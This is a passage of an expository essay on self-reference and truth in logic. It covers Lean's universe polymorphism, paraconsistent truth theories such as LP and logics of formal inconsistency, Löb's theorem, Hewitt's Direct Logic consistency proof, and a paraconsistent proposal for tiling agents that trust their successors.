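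With fixed levels, users would have to write the same definition many times. *Functional Programming in Lean* gives an example in which a definition of lists at the lowest level for data works for lists of numbers but not for lists of types, and a definition one level up fails for lists of lists of types. Lean avoids this repetition by allowing a variable in place of the level, which is called universe polymorphism. It infers most levels from how people use a definition and rejects definitions whose levels don't fit. In a Lean Community (2022) forum discussion, Mario Carneiro described Lean as a conservative extension of a version without this feature, which means that the feature saves users work but doesn't let them prove anything new in the simpler version's language. Mathematicians have built very large libraries in Lean and rarely write a level by hand.

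Some apparent self-reference is allowed. *Polymorphic Universes*, Sozeau's chapter in the manual for the proof assistant Rocq, gives the example of the identity function, which returns its input. By default, Rocq gives the function's definition a single level and rejects applying the function to itself. If the user makes the definition polymorphic, the two occurrences can have different levels, and Rocq accepts the application. Similarly, a program could supply the missing numbers in "Every sentence on the leave page is true" and update them whenever an editor changed the page.

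The program could not assign levels to Nixon's and Dean's assertions, since each would need a higher level than the other. Polymorphism would at best turn Dean's assertion into a series, in which Dean at level 2 denies what Nixon said at level 1, Nixon at level 3 denies what Dean said at level 2, and so on. Dean meant to deny everything Nixon said, but no member of the series does that. Lean also computes its levels from the text of the definitions, whereas the level of Dean's assertion depends on what Nixon happened to say. That difference matters less for software, because a program can read every file in the system. But an edit to one file could change the levels of sentences in many others, and an edit that created a circular reference would leave some of them without a level.

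The comparison is also limited because Lean's universes classify types, while Tarski's levels classify sentences by their use of "true". Lean puts all propositions in a single universe at the bottom, and a proposition can be about every proposition, including itself, such as the proposition that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. Lean can allow this without Tarski's levels because its propositions are not pieces of stored text, and it has no predicate that takes the text of an arbitrary Lean sentence and yields the proposition it expresses. By Tarski's theorem, Lean could not define such a predicate for all its sentences and remain consistent. Hewitt wants a system that can go from any stored sentence to the proposition it expresses. Lean's libraries are therefore good evidence that people can work with automatic levels, but not that levels would suit a system of documents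 that assess one another.

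## Truth predicates in paraconsistent logics

If a manual and a program comment contain statements about each other's truth, formalizing them requires a single truth predicate that applies to every sentence, including sentences that contain it. Tarski's theorem rules out such a predicate in a consistent classical theory, but a theory in a logic without explosion can be inconsistent and still useful. LP, the three-valued logic in which the values *true* and *both* count as true, can satisfy the truth schema for all its own sentences, but only with a conditional for which modus ponens fails.

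### A model in which the liar is both true and false

Logicians show this by building a model that gives every sentence one of LP's three values. Kripke designed the construction for a logic with the value *neither* instead of *both*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, Bradley Dowden, Graham Priest, Albert Visser and Peter Woodruff published versions in 1984 that let truth and falsity overlap.

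We start with a language that lacks the word "true", in which every sentence has a classical value. "Employee 7 is active", for example, is *true*. We then add the truth predicate and fix its values in stages:

1. At the start, every sentence of the form "A is true" has the value *both*. LP's tables give the values of longer sentences.
2. If A is now plainly *true*, "A is true" becomes *true* as well. If A is plainly *false*, "A is true" becomes *false*. Otherwise it stays *both*.
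3. We recalculate the longer sentences and repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In the first round, "'Employee 7 is active' is true" becomes *true*. In the second round, the sentence formed by applying the truth predicate to that one also becomes *true*, and so on. The liar sentence λ is the negation of "λ is true". These two sentences start with the value *both*, and no round changes their value because negation leaves *both* unchanged.

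Once a sentence has a plain value, it keeps that value in every later round, because in LP's tables changing one part of a sentence from *both* to a plain value never changes a plain value the whole sentence already has. Each round can therefore only add to the sentences with plain values, so the process must stop, though perhaps only after infinitely many rounds. Logicians call the result a fixed point because another round would change nothing. At a fixed point, A and "A is true" have the same value for every sentence A.

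This model proves that the theory is not trivial:

1. A and "A is true" have the same value, so every instance of the truth schema is at least true.
2. A valid inference in LP never leads from premises that are at least true to a conclusion that is plainly false.
3. "Employee 7 earns nine million euros" is plainly false in the model.
4. Hence no one can derive that sentence from the truth schema and the facts about employees, even though "λ and not λ" is derivable.

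The values also depend on the facts, as Kripke wanted. If the manual gives the wrong number of holidays and the other comments are true, the two sentences in which the manual and the comment assess each other become plainly true after a few rounds. If everything else in both texts is correct, the two sentences keep the value *both*. Nobody has to assign levels, and editing the holiday page changes the values without any change to the two sentences.

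The same construction works when the initial language contains conflicts. If "Employee 12 is active" already has the value *both*, then "'Employee 12 is active' is true" stays *both*. LP therefore handles conflicting records and paradoxes of truth together.

The fixed point is valuable because it makes A and "A is true" interchangeable, which the truth schema alone does not do in LP. A biconditional in LP is at least true whenever one side has the value *both*, so every instance of the schema was at least true even before the first round, when every claim about truth was still both true and false. At the fixed point, a reasoner who accepts that a sentence in the manual is true can assert the sentence itself. The schema does not justify this step, because LP lacks modus ponens.

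### Where Curry's derivation fails

Curry's sentence C reads "If C is true, then B", where B is the claim that Employee 12 earns nine million euros. With LP's original conditional, this means "C is not true, or B". If C has the value *both* and B is *false*, then "C is not true" is *both*, so the whole sentence is *both* too. C therefore has a stable value, as the liar sentence does.

LP proves C. Excluded middle gives "C is not true, or C is true". Replacing "C is true" with C in the second half gives "C is not true, or C is not true, or B". Dropping the repetition leaves "C is not true, or B", which is C. A reasoner in LP must therefore accept both "C is true" and "If C is true, then B". Curry's derivation fails at its final step, the modus ponens from these two sentences to B, because the premises have the value *both* while B is *false*. The earlier use of modus ponens, under the supposition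 that C is true, fails for the same reason, but the proof above avoids that step.

This failure affects ordinary uses of the truth predicate. If an auditor certifies that everything in the manual is true, the office can infer each rule in the manual but cannot apply it, unless it reasons in minimally inconsistent LP.

The same loss underlies an old complaint that non-classical logics are too weak for mathematics. The usual reply is to prove that classical logic remains available in unproblematic contexts. Fiore and Rosenblatt, in *Recapture Results and Classical Logic*, point out that these proofs typically concern a purely logical language and do not extend neatly to the vocabulary that motivates the change of logic.

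Some logicians accept the loss of modus ponens. David Ripley, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, defends this by treating logic as a guide to what one may accept and reject together. Suppose it is incoherent to reject A, and incoherent to accept A while rejecting B. A person can still coherently reject B by neither accepting nor rejecting A. On this account inferences cannot be freely chained, because A may be a theorem, and B may follow from A, without B being a theorem.

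### Why a stronger "if" must lose contraction

Most logicians who want an unrestricted truth predicate would rather have a conditional that supports modus ponens. The conditional that lets LP users apply their rules counts "if A then B" as plainly false when A is at least true and B is plainly false. With this conditional, Curry's sentence has no possible value. If B is *false*, the table shows what happens:

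| Value given to "C is true" | Resulting value of "If C is true, then B" |
|---|---|
| *true* | *false* |
| *both* | *false* |
| *false* | *true* |

C is the sentence in the second column, so the two columns would have to agree in some row. They agree in no row, so no model contains the truth predicate, this conditional and a false B.

The trouble isn't peculiar to one table. It arises for any conditional that supports modus ponens and contraction, the step from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B". Since C is interchangeable with "if C then B", the proof is short:

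1. If C, then C. (Every sentence implies itself.)
2. If C, then if C then B. (From line 1, replacing the second C.)
3. If C, then B. (Contraction.)
4. C. (Line 3 is interchangeable with C.)
5. B. (From lines 3 and 4, by modus ponens.)

Few logicians have wanted to deny line 1, and anyone who accepts it and keeps modus ponens has to remove contraction. Moh Shaw-Kwei first proposed this in 1954.

Contraction looks like a technicality, but people rely on it whenever they use one supposition twice. Take two rules about Employee 9:

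1. If Employee 9 is active, Employee 9 has a badge.
2. If Employee 9 is active, then if Employee 9 has a badge, the register lists it.

A clerk would conclude that if Employee 9 is active, the register lists the badge. This inference uses the assumption "Employee 9 is active" twice, once for each rule. Without contraction, the clerk gets at most "If Employee 9 is active, then if Employee 9 is active, the register lists the badge", and cannot shorten it. A logician who rejects contraction cannot allow the clerk's pattern of reasoning as an exception, because contraction is a special case of it. If "Employee 9 is active" replaces "Employee 9 has a badge", the first rule becomes trivially true and the second becomes the sentence that contraction shortens.

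If the office has established that Employee 9 is active, it can still apply the rules one after the other and conclude that the register lists the badge. The loss affects conclusions that remain conditional, such as plans, warnings and general policies. Most mathematical theorems are also conditional, and their proofs use the assumption many times.

The sentence "If A, and if A then B, then B", which states modus ponens as a truth rather than a rule, must also be given up. Robert Meyer, Richard Routley and Michael Dunn showed in 1979 that it brings the paradox back. Applied to C, it gives "If C and C, then B", because "if C then B" is interchangeable with C. If "C and C" amounts to C, this becomes "If C, then B", and the earlier proof continues from line 3. A reasoner may therefore use modus ponens but cannot state that it works using the same "if" and an ordinary "and".

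Contraction follows from modus ponens under a supposition and conditional proof, which turns a derivation of B from A into "if A then B", so anyone who rejects contraction must also reject one of these more familiar principles. In Priest's, Field's and Beall's earlier theories, contraction fails for the conditional. Field and Beall give up conditional proof, so in Curry's derivation they accept B under the supposition that C is true but do not infer "If C is true, then B". One explanation is that impossible situations affect whether a conditional is true but not whether an inference is valid. Elia Zardini and others stop the derivation one step earlier by counting how often a proof uses each supposition, so that B follows from C taken twice, but not from C taken once.

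A variant of the paradox makes it harder to defend the refusal of conditional proof. In *Two Flavors of Curry's Paradox*, Murzi and Beall (2013) replace the conditional with a claim about validity, as in "B follows from this sentence". Suppose the sentence holds. Then B follows from it, so B holds too. This argument shows that B follows from the sentence, so the sentence holds, and therefore so does B. Denying that an argument someone has just given is valid is harder than denying that every valid argument has a corresponding true "if". Murzi and Beall take this as a reason to count suppositions, as Zardini does. Field argues in *Disarming a Paradox of Validity* that such a radical change is unnecessary.

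Removing contraction from one conditional may not be enough to block Curry's paradox. In Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic, where the middle value does not count as true, the conditional lacks contraction. But Moh noticed that the doubled conditional "if A, then if A then B" satisfies both modus ponens and contraction, so a Curry sentence written with it makes the theory trivial. A logician therefore has to check every conditional definable in the language, and a richer language can have more of them.

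### Saying that a sentence is only true

LP users can state that the liar is both true and false, but they have trouble stating that an ordinary sentence is true and not also false. The natural wording is "A is true, and 'not A' is not true". Because the truth predicate is transparent, the second half is equivalent to "not not A", which is equivalent to A. The whole sentence is therefore equivalent to A, so it is at least true when A is the liar. For the same reason, "The liar is neither true nor false" is equivalent to "The liar is both true and false".

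The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this is a real defect. It would be one for the personnel office, which needs to distinguish records that are only true from disputed ones. The logics of formal inconsistency solve this directly with an operator ∘, where ∘A marks A as consistent. In LP, ∘A is *true* if A is only true or only false, and *false* if A is *both*. "A and ∘A" then means that A is only true.

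We can also use the operator to define a new negation, ~A, as "¬A and ∘A", which means "A is only false". If A is *true*, ~A is *false*. If A is *both*, ~A is *false* because ∘A is *false*. If A is *false*, ~A is *true*. So in every case, exactly one of A and ~A is at least true, as with classical negation.

Let D be the sentence "D is only false", or ~T(⌜D⌝). D is *false* if "D is true" has the value *true* or *both*, and *true* if "D is true" has the value *false*. D and "D is true" should have the same value but never do, as in the table for Curry's sentence. Barrio, Pailos and Szmuc, in *A Paraconsistent Route to Semantic Closure*, prove this for every many-valued theory that has a transparent truth predicate, can define a classical negation and lets a name refer to the sentence containing it. Such a theory has no model, so by the usual definition of validity every sentence follows from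 it.

Da Costa's system C₁ contains all of classical logic that does not involve negation, including a conditional with modus ponens and contraction. If a truth schema stated with that conditional is added, one can prove everything using Curry's original sentence, even without a sentence like D.

### Repairs for the consistency operator

Barrio and colleagues keep the operator and the transparent truth predicate and weaken self-reference. They distinguish strong from weak self-reference. In strong self-reference, a sentence contains a name for itself, as when Kripke gives the name "Jack" to the sentence "Jack is short". In weak self-reference, a sentence is only equivalent to a statement about itself, and the strength of that equivalence depends on the conditional.

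Their logic, MSC, has a conditional that doesn't obey modus ponens. If A is *both* and B is *false*, "if A then B" is *both*, so it counts as true. Instead of D, they consider a simple sentence p together with the equivalence "p if and only if p is only false". If p is *both*, then "p is only false" is *false*, but the equivalence is *both* and therefore acceptable.

The proof of non-triviality uses a model that gives the value *both* to every simple sentence. Any equivalence with such a sentence on one side is then at least true, whatever is on the other side, so all the self-referential equivalences hold. The sentence ∘p is *false*, so the theory is not trivial. The truth schema also holds for every sentence, because A and "A is true" always have the same value. A liar sentence provides a constant with the value *both*, so the theory can express every truth table for the three values, which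 MSC alone cannot do.

This proves that the theory is safe, but it is less clear that the theory contains the sentence that caused the trouble. D was supposed to mean that D is only false. In the model, p has the value *both* while "p is only false" has the value *false*, so the two sentences don't have the same content. The restriction is also hard to enforce in a collection of documents. If line 40 of a file reads "Line 40 of this file is only false", the words "line 40" refer to that sentence and not to an equivalent one. The published construction also leaves out circles of sentences that refer to one another, such as Nixon's and Dean's assertions, though Barrio and colleagues expect extending it to them to be tedious but not difficult.

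Another repair keeps strong self-reference and limits the truth predicate. Picollo's *Truth in a Logic of Formal Inconsistency* (2021) combines logics of this family with Kripke's fixed points and studies the strength of the resulting theories of truth. The construction described for LP does not work unchanged once ∘ is in the language, because a later round can overturn a plain value assigned in an earlier one. When A changes from *both* to *true*, for example, ∘A changes from *false* to *true*.

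The simplest way to avoid this is to run the construction on sentences without ∘ and add ∘ afterwards. The truth schema then holds for all sentences that lack ∘, including the liar and the version of Curry's sentence that uses LP's original conditional, but not for D. This restores a small part of Tarski's hierarchy. An office could still say which records are only true, and its documents could comment on one another's truth, but it could not apply the truth schema to its own statements about consistency.

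Both repairs assume that ∘A itself always has a plain value. Omori, Priest and Weber (2025) question this in *The (In)Consistency of Consistency*, arguing that consistency may itself be inconsistent, even on the interpretation preferred by Walter Carnielli, one of the main developers of these logics. They therefore consider other treatments of the operator, mainly non-deterministic semantics, in which the value of A does not always determine the value of a longer sentence such as ∘A.

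This could help with D. Suppose "D is true" has the value *both*, and ∘ applied to it may also have that value. Then "D is only false" combines two sentences with the value *both*, so it has that value too, and D is stable. The defined negation ~ is no longer classical, and the proof of triviality fails.

The drawback is that ∘ no longer serves its original purpose. A, ¬A and ∘A can now all be at least true while some B is plainly false, so marking a sentence as consistent does not restore disjunctive syllogism for it. The change also helps the personnel office, because contradicting a record marked as consistent now makes the mark another disputed entry instead of making the whole theory trivial.

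### What each theory restricts

Arthur Prior observed in 1955 that the paradoxes with "not" and those with "if" depend on the same features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this observation into a general proof. Let N(A) be any sentence built from A, such as "not A" or "if A then B", and suppose that two principles hold:

- **Clash:** a theory that contains A and N(A) also contains B.
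- **Collapse:** if N(A) follows from A, the theory contains N(A).

Suppose also that some sentence M is interchangeable with N(M). M follows from itself, so N(M) follows from M. By collapse, the theory contains N(M), and therefore M too. By clash, it then contains every sentence B, so it is trivial.

For "not A", clash is explosion, and collapse is self-refutation. For "if A then B", clash is modus ponens and collapse is a form of contraction. For the defined negation ~, both principles hold automatically, so the only remedies are to prevent M from existing or to stop the language from defining ~. Every theory of truth must therefore give something up for each of these forms that its language contains:

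| Theory | Restriction for "not" | Restriction for "if" | Further restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarski's hierarchy | none | none | "true" applies only to sentences of lower languages |
| LP with its original conditional | explosion | modus ponens | none |
| Priest's later theories | explosion | contraction | none |
| Field's theory | self-refutation | contraction | none |
| MSC, from Barrio and colleagues | explosion | modus ponens | self-reference only through equivalences |
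| LP with ∘ added after the fixed point | explosion | modus ponens | no truth schema for sentences with ∘ |

The table includes Field's theory for comparison because it keeps explosion and rejects excluded middle instead. The February 2010 version of Direct Logic had both self-refutation and explosion, so no sentence in it could be interchangeable with its own negation. An unrestricted truth predicate with a liar sentence would therefore have made it trivial. Hewitt limited the corresponding step in Direct Logic, so that a reasoner may turn a proposition into a stored sentence and back, and treat the result as equivalent to the original, only for some propositions.

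## Can a reasoner trust its own proofs?

Suppose the personnel office's reasoning program keeps a log of everything it has proved but deletes the proofs to save space. The log contains the line "Proved: badge 7 opens the front door". To use that line, the program must infer that badge 7 opens the front door from the fact that it proved this. The soundness principle is that whatever the theory proves holds, so it permits this inference for every sentence. If we write □A for "the theory proves A", the principle is □A → A. A theory with enough arithmetic can express □A using numerical codes for sentences and proofs.

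The soundness principle is easily confused with the undisputed rule that a reasoner who has just proved A may use A on the next line. That rule requires no statement about proofs. The soundness principle matters when the reasoner no longer has the proof, or is only supposing that one exists.

The principle is also one half of the truth schema, with "provable" in place of "true". A theory can include it without implying that everything true is provable, so one might expect such a theory to avoid the paradoxes of truth.

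### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does not escape. The theorem covers classical theories that contain some arithmetic and meet three conditions:

1. If the theory proves A, it also proves □A.
2. The theory proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), which says that modus ponens leads from provable sentences to provable sentences.
3. The theory proves □A → □□A, which is the first condition stated inside the theory.

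Löb's theorem says that if such a theory proves □A → A for some sentence A, then it proves A. The proof uses a relative of Curry's sentence, "If this sentence is provable, then A":

1. C ↔ (□C → A). (Fixed-point theorem.)
2. □A → A. (Assumption.)
3. □C → □(□C → A). (From line 1, by conditions 1 and 2.)
4. □C → (□□C → □A). (From line 3, by condition 2.)
5. □C → □A. (From line 4, since □C yields □□C by condition 3.)
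6. □C → A. (From lines 5 and 2.)
7. C. (From lines 6 and 1.)
8. □C. (From line 7, by condition 1.)
9. A. (From lines 6 and 8, by modus ponens.)

A theory that included the soundness principle for every sentence would therefore prove every sentence, including the one about the nine million euros. A consistent theory can prove □A → A only if it can also prove A. The office's program could rely on the log entry about badge 7 only if it could prove the entry again from the data.

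Gödel's second theorem follows if we let A be "0 = 1". Arithmetic refutes that sentence, so □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to saying that the theory does not prove 0 = 1, which in classical logic means that the theory is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives Gödel's 1931 claim that no sufficiently strong, axiomatizable and consistent theory can prove its own consistency. Hewitt's defence will depend on the requirement that the theory be axiomatizable, which means that a program can list its axioms, and so its theorems.

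Both theorems also depend on the three conditions. Davis (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, relays a message from Juliette Kennedy saying that logicians have long debated whether Gödel's second theorem is established, mostly because of conditions of this kind. The theorems do not apply to some weak theories. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, studies theories with an axiom that declares the theory itself consistent. Adding such an axiom makes most theories inconsistent, but Willard's exceptions stay consistent because they do not prove that any two numbers have both a sum and a product.

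### Hewitt's proof that mathematics is consistent

Hewitt wants a powerful theory, so this way out is closed. The 2015 revision of *Inconsistency Robustness in Foundations* (Hewitt, 2009) instead assumes the soundness principle for the classical part of Direct Logic, which Hewitt calls Mathematics. It then gives a short proof:

1. Suppose that Mathematics is not consistent.
2. Then there is a proposition P such that Mathematics proves "P and not P". (Definition of consistency.)
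3. P and not P. (Soundness principle.)
4. Hence Mathematics is consistent. (Proof by contradiction.)

Hewitt explains the soundness principle as the rule that one can use a theorem in a proof. The undisputed form of that rule covers only theorems already proved, and at line 2 the reasoner only supposes that a proof of "P and not P" exists. Line 3 therefore needs the full principle, to which Löb's theorem applies.

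Hewitt agrees that the principle is incompatible with Gödel's methods. Hewitt (2021), in *Self-Proof of Consistency*, states that adding it to the provability axioms Gödel used in 1931 would have made them inconsistent. The conflict is easy to see with Gödel's own sentence G, which is equivalent to "G is not provable":

1. Suppose that G is provable. Then G holds, by the soundness principle, so G is not provable.
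2. The supposition contradicts itself, so G is not provable.
3. That is what G says, so we have proved G.
4. Hence G is provable, which contradicts line 2.

Most logicians conclude that a theory must do without the soundness principle, because arithmetic is enough to construct G. Hewitt keeps the principle and excludes G, crediting the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein with noticing that G leads to a contradiction. Hewitt compares this strategy to "monster-barring", a term from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. For an ordinary solid with flat faces, the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. For a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, it is 4. Monster-barring here means defining "polyhedron" more narrowly to exclude the hollow cube.

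Hewitt uses types to exclude G, a proposition equivalent to its own unprovability. In 2010 he had only limited which propositions a reasoner may turn into stored sentences and back, but types are meant to keep propositions like G out of the language entirely. The 2015 rules build each proposition from parts that already exist. From a proposition P, one can form "P is not provable", then "'P is not provable' is not provable", and so on. Each is a new proposition, and no rule produces one like G. Programs may still call themselves, because the restriction applies only to propositions.

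### What the proof is worth

Even if types remove G, the consistency proof gives no evidence that Mathematics is consistent, because the proof doesn't depend on which axioms the theory has. If we added "0 = 1" to the axioms, every line of the proof would still be correct by the rules, so the inconsistent theory would also prove that it is consistent.

Hewitt recognized from the start that a theory's proof of its own consistency does not establish that it is consistent. The 2015 text notes that the rules of classical mathematics prove consistency whatever the other axioms are, and that the system's usefulness depends on whether Mathematics is in fact consistent. As evidence that it is, the text points out that the known paradoxes do not arise, although people have had millennia to devise them. In 2021 Hewitt wrote more directly that the consistency proof is unconvincing because "the proof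 is valid even if the theory is inconsistent".

That concession also removes most of the conflict with Gödel. Logicians who ask for a proof of consistency usually want a reason to trust a theory, and Hewitt no longer claims that his proof provides one. The remaining conflict is over his formal claim that a strong, consistent theory can prove the sentence "I am consistent."

In 2021, Hewitt turned to models for actual reassurance. A theory is consistent if all its axioms hold in some structure, but the proof that such a structure exists also takes place in some theory. Kennedy's message mentions Kuratowski's result that set theory, which builds its universe in stages, cannot prove that one of these stages is a model of set theory. If it could, there would be an earliest such stage. Everything that set theory proves would hold there, so this stage would have to contain an even earlier one that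 is also a model, which is impossible. The argument uses neither the three conditions nor a self-referential sentence. If the same limit applies to Hewitt's theories, the proof that they have models must come from a stronger theory, as in Tarski's hierarchy.

### Rebuilding the fixed point from text

Types stop a reasoner from building G out of propositions, but Gödel built it out of numbers. *Axiomatic Syntax* (Friedman 2003) states a lemma that shows how little this requires. If a version of arithmetic has symbols for enough computable functions, then for any property φ of numbers that it can express, there is an arithmetical expression t, a short calculation, whose value is the code of the sentence φ(t). Every part of t is an ordinary number expression, so type checking does not rule it out.

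Holmes made the corresponding point about type theory in *sentences talking about themselves* (2003), long before Hewitt's consistency proof. If one of the types consists of expressions of the theory's own language, or simply of character strings, the theory can still define what it means for a sentence to express its own provability. It can describe which strings are provable by given rules and the function that turns a string A into the string for "A is provable". Direct Logic has a type of sentences and is meant for reasoning about stored text.

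Hewitt replies that propositions are not strings. For every real number x, there is a different proposition that some number equals x, so there are more propositions than strings. The 2015 text adds that a sentence is a grammatical tree that can contain real numbers themselves. The tree for "π is less than π + 1" can contain the number π, whereas a string can only describe how to calculate π, and parsing that string gives a different and much larger tree. So no system of codes can cover every sentence, and Hewitt concludes that this excludes the known paradoxes.

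The reply shows that some propositions have no code. But a paradox needs only one sentence, and Friedman's lemma supplies one that is ordinary text. Hewitt must therefore also claim that provability by written proofs differs from provability in Mathematics. We can use an argument that is not in Hewitt's papers to test how much this claim would help.

The proofs that people can write down with the published rules form a written system. A program can check each proof line by line, so arithmetic can express "there is a written proof of this text", and Gödel's second theorem applies to the system. Hewitt wrote down his consistency proof, so it belongs to this system. The next question is whether the system can prove that whatever has a written proof is a theorem of Mathematics.

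- If it can, Hewitt's result implies that no written proof ends in a contradiction. The written system then proves its own consistency in Gödel's sense, so it is inconsistent.
- If it cannot, the theorem "Mathematics is consistent" does not tell a programmer whether the written rules lead to a contradiction.

The second answer is the only safe one, but it is awkward for Hewitt, who wants computers to formalize all inferences about their own reasoning.

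### Proofs that nobody can write down

The soundness principle also causes trouble without any self-referential proposition. Hewitt adapts an argument that the logician Alonzo Church published in 1934:

1. Suppose that a program lists all the theorems of Mathematics, and that Mathematics proves that the program never gets stuck.
2. Some of these theorems say that a certain program returns a number for every input. Call the programs f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, in the order of the list.
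3. Let d be the program that, for input n, runs fₙ on n and adds 1.
4. Each fₙ always returns a number, because Mathematics proves that it does. So d always returns a number too, and Mathematics can prove this.
5. Then d is on the list, say as f₇. But d(7) is f₇(7) + 1, which is d(7) + 1, and no number is one greater than itself.

Line 4 needs the soundness principle, although Hewitt does not name it there. To prove in Mathematics that d always returns a number, one must infer "every fₙ always returns a number" from "every fₙ has a proof that it does". Ordinary arithmetic does not allow that inference in general, so the contradiction does not arise there, and a program can list its theorems. Hewitt keeps the inference and concludes that no program of the kind in line 1 exists. Mathematics is then not axiomatizable in the sense of Gödel's theorem, so the theorem does not apply to it as a whole.

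A program can list every written proof by generating all strings and checking each one. If no program can list the theorems, some theorems must have proofs that no string can express. *Strong Types for Direct Logic* (Hewitt, 2017) accepts this consequence for its theory of the natural numbers, and also says that no program can decide in general whether a proof in that theory is correct. These are strange properties for a logic that Hewitt recommends to software engineers. As *computation and truth* (2015) explains, mechanical reasoning manipulates strings over a finite alphabet by finitely many rules. A computer could therefore never store or use the proofs that no string can express, and Gödel's theorem still applies to the written ones.

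The 2017 paper goes further and claims that every true proposition about the natural numbers is provable in the theory. Its proof assumes that a proposition is true, then assumes its negation, derives a contradiction, and concludes that the proposition is provable. But the proposition's truth was a premise, so the argument shows only that the proposition follows from itself. The claim also removes the apparent advantage of the soundness principle over the truth schema. If the provable propositions are exactly the true ones, "provable" means the same as "true" for practical purposes, and G becomes a liar sentence.

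### Whether the types form levels

Hewitt began by rejecting Tarski's levels. Whether types bring those levels back depends on the version of his rules. The 2015 rules use types to separate propositions from numbers, sentences and proofs, but they put all propositions in a single type instead of arranging them in levels. The statement that Mathematics is consistent is about all propositions, including itself.

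By 2017 the propositions have numbered orders. The induction axiom for the natural numbers covers properties of order 1, and the proof that arithmetic is consistent involves a contradictory proposition of order 1. One of the paper's definitions takes a property of any order and returns a property of the next order up. In 2021 Hewitt rejected Gödel's sentence because its construction "violates restrictions on orders for propositions". Under these restrictions, a proposition that a variable proposition is unprovable must have a higher order than the variable proposition, so no proposition can express its own unprovability.

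These orders are levels, and they resemble those in Bertrand Russell's ramified theory of types, which sorts propositions by order for the same purpose. Hewitt had said in the announcement *Panel on "Inconsistency Robustness in Foundations of Mathematics" at IR'14* (Hewitt, 2014) that people generally regard the ramified theory as a failure. Unlike Russell, Hewitt gives no orders to numbers, which makes ordinary arithmetic easier. But for statements about propositions and proofs, the later system restricts self-reference by stratification, which the programme set out to avoid.

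### Agents that trust their successors

The other attempt to keep the soundness principle gives up classical logic. It comes from a problem about an agent that can build its own successor. Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. It wants to build an improved version that uses the same theory and follows the same rule, but first it wants a proof that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

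The agent knows that the successor will act only on a proof. It therefore has to get from "the theory proves that this action achieves the goal" to "this action achieves the goal", which is an instance of the soundness principle. By Löb's theorem, a consistent classical agent can take this step only for actions that it could have checked itself, so it gains little by delegating. It could give the successor a weaker theory whose soundness it can prove, but then each generation would reason in a weaker theory than the last. Researchers call an agent that keeps producing versions of itself a tiling agent, and this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

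*Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)* proposes a solution. IAFF User 4 posted it on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The draft constructs PA*, a version of arithmetic based on LP, the three-valued logic that can satisfy the truth schema without becoming trivial. It claims that PA* proves its own soundness principle, and that an agent using PA* can therefore accept a successor's conclusions. One commenter in *Tiling Agents*, the discussion of the draft, notes that the principle must also work with number variables, so that the agent can trust a claim about whichever action the successor chooses without knowing the choice in advance.

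The same commenter asks whether a proof that an action achieves the goal still means that it does. The procrastination paradox shows that it need not. Suppose an agent must make sure that somebody eventually presses a button, and each day's agent presses it unless it can prove that a later agent will. Monday's agent reasons as follows:

1. Tuesday's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will press it.
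2. If Tuesday's agent presses it, the job gets done.
3. If Tuesday's agent has a proof, a later agent will press the button, by the soundness principle.
4. Either way, a later agent will press it, so there is no need to press it today.

Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on, so no agent ever presses the button. Each agent has a proof that the goal will be achieved, but the conclusion of that proof is false.

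The commenter also asks whether PA* does better than ordinary arithmetic with an added axiom that the extended theory is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, that theory is inconsistent, so an agent using it could prove that any action achieves any goal. If PA* is non-trivial, at least one sentence is unprovable in it, so it avoids this extreme, but what it proves about buttons could still be false. The commenter suggests looking for a restricted class of sentences for which proof implies truth. The draft's author replied that almost everything of interest in PA* is consistent, but did not prove this or identify such a class.

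A second commenter raises the problem of an agent that proves both that an action achieves the goal and that it does not. The draft suggests that the agent could respond when it notices the contradiction, but the commenter objects that the formal agent simply acts when it finds a proof. One could change the rule so that the agent acts only if it proves "the action achieves the goal, and it is not the case that the action achieves the opposite". The commenter suspects that this would bring back the old difficulties, because "consistently" is hard to express in a paraconsistent logic. The author thinks the new rule might work because it requires the goal to be true and not also false.

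The commenter is right about LP's original conditional. Without an added operator, LP cannot express that a sentence is true and not also false, so a goal that is both achieved and not achieved still passes the new test.

A more basic difficulty is that the original conditional lacks modus ponens, so an agent that knows there is a proof that the action achieves the goal still cannot conclude that it does. PA* can contain the soundness principle, but the agent cannot apply it to a successor's proof in the ordinary way.

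This also helps answer another question from the discussion, about which step of Löb's proof fails in PA*. The author guessed that a logic of this kind must reject the sentence "If A, and if A then B, then B", or that the fixed point in Löb's proof might not exist there. With LP's original conditional, the sentence is valid, as every classical logical truth is, but the rule of modus ponens fails. Löb's proof depends on that rule at line 9 and on similar chaining earlier.

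A stronger conditional would let the agent apply the principle. The conditional of RM3, a related three-valued logic, is incompatible with the truth schema, although the author expected otherwise. It supports both modus ponens and contraction, so Curry's sentence makes the theory trivial. The author had warned of this danger for conditionals that obey contraction. A usable version of PA* would need a conditional with modus ponens but without contraction, and a proof that the soundness principle still holds for it.

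The author planned to write a minimal formal description while programming an interpreter for the logic, but the draft seems to have had no sequel. Later entries on LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* topic page include attempts to use probability and logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. One of these entries is *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*.

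## How much of the hierarchy the alternatives recover

In Tarski's hierarchy, each theory can prove that everything the theory below it proves is true. The designers of PA* and Direct Logic wanted a theory that could prove the same about itself. A theory with one truth predicate and no levels can still recover part of the hierarchy, and logicians know exactly how much two such theories recover.

### What another level adds to arithmetic

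A theory in a weaker logic lacks some classical logical truths, so it never contains a classical theory, however much it proves about truth. In *On the costs of nonclassical logic*, Halbach and Nicolai suggest comparing what the theories prove to be true, particularly what they prove about numbers. This is fair because the non-classical theories they discuss also reason classically about numbers.

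Ordinary arithmetic doesn't mention truth, but a truth predicate still leads to new theorems about numbers. The first level above arithmetic can reason as follows:

1. Every axiom of arithmetic is true₁.
2. Every rule of inference leads from true₁ sentences to true₁ sentences.
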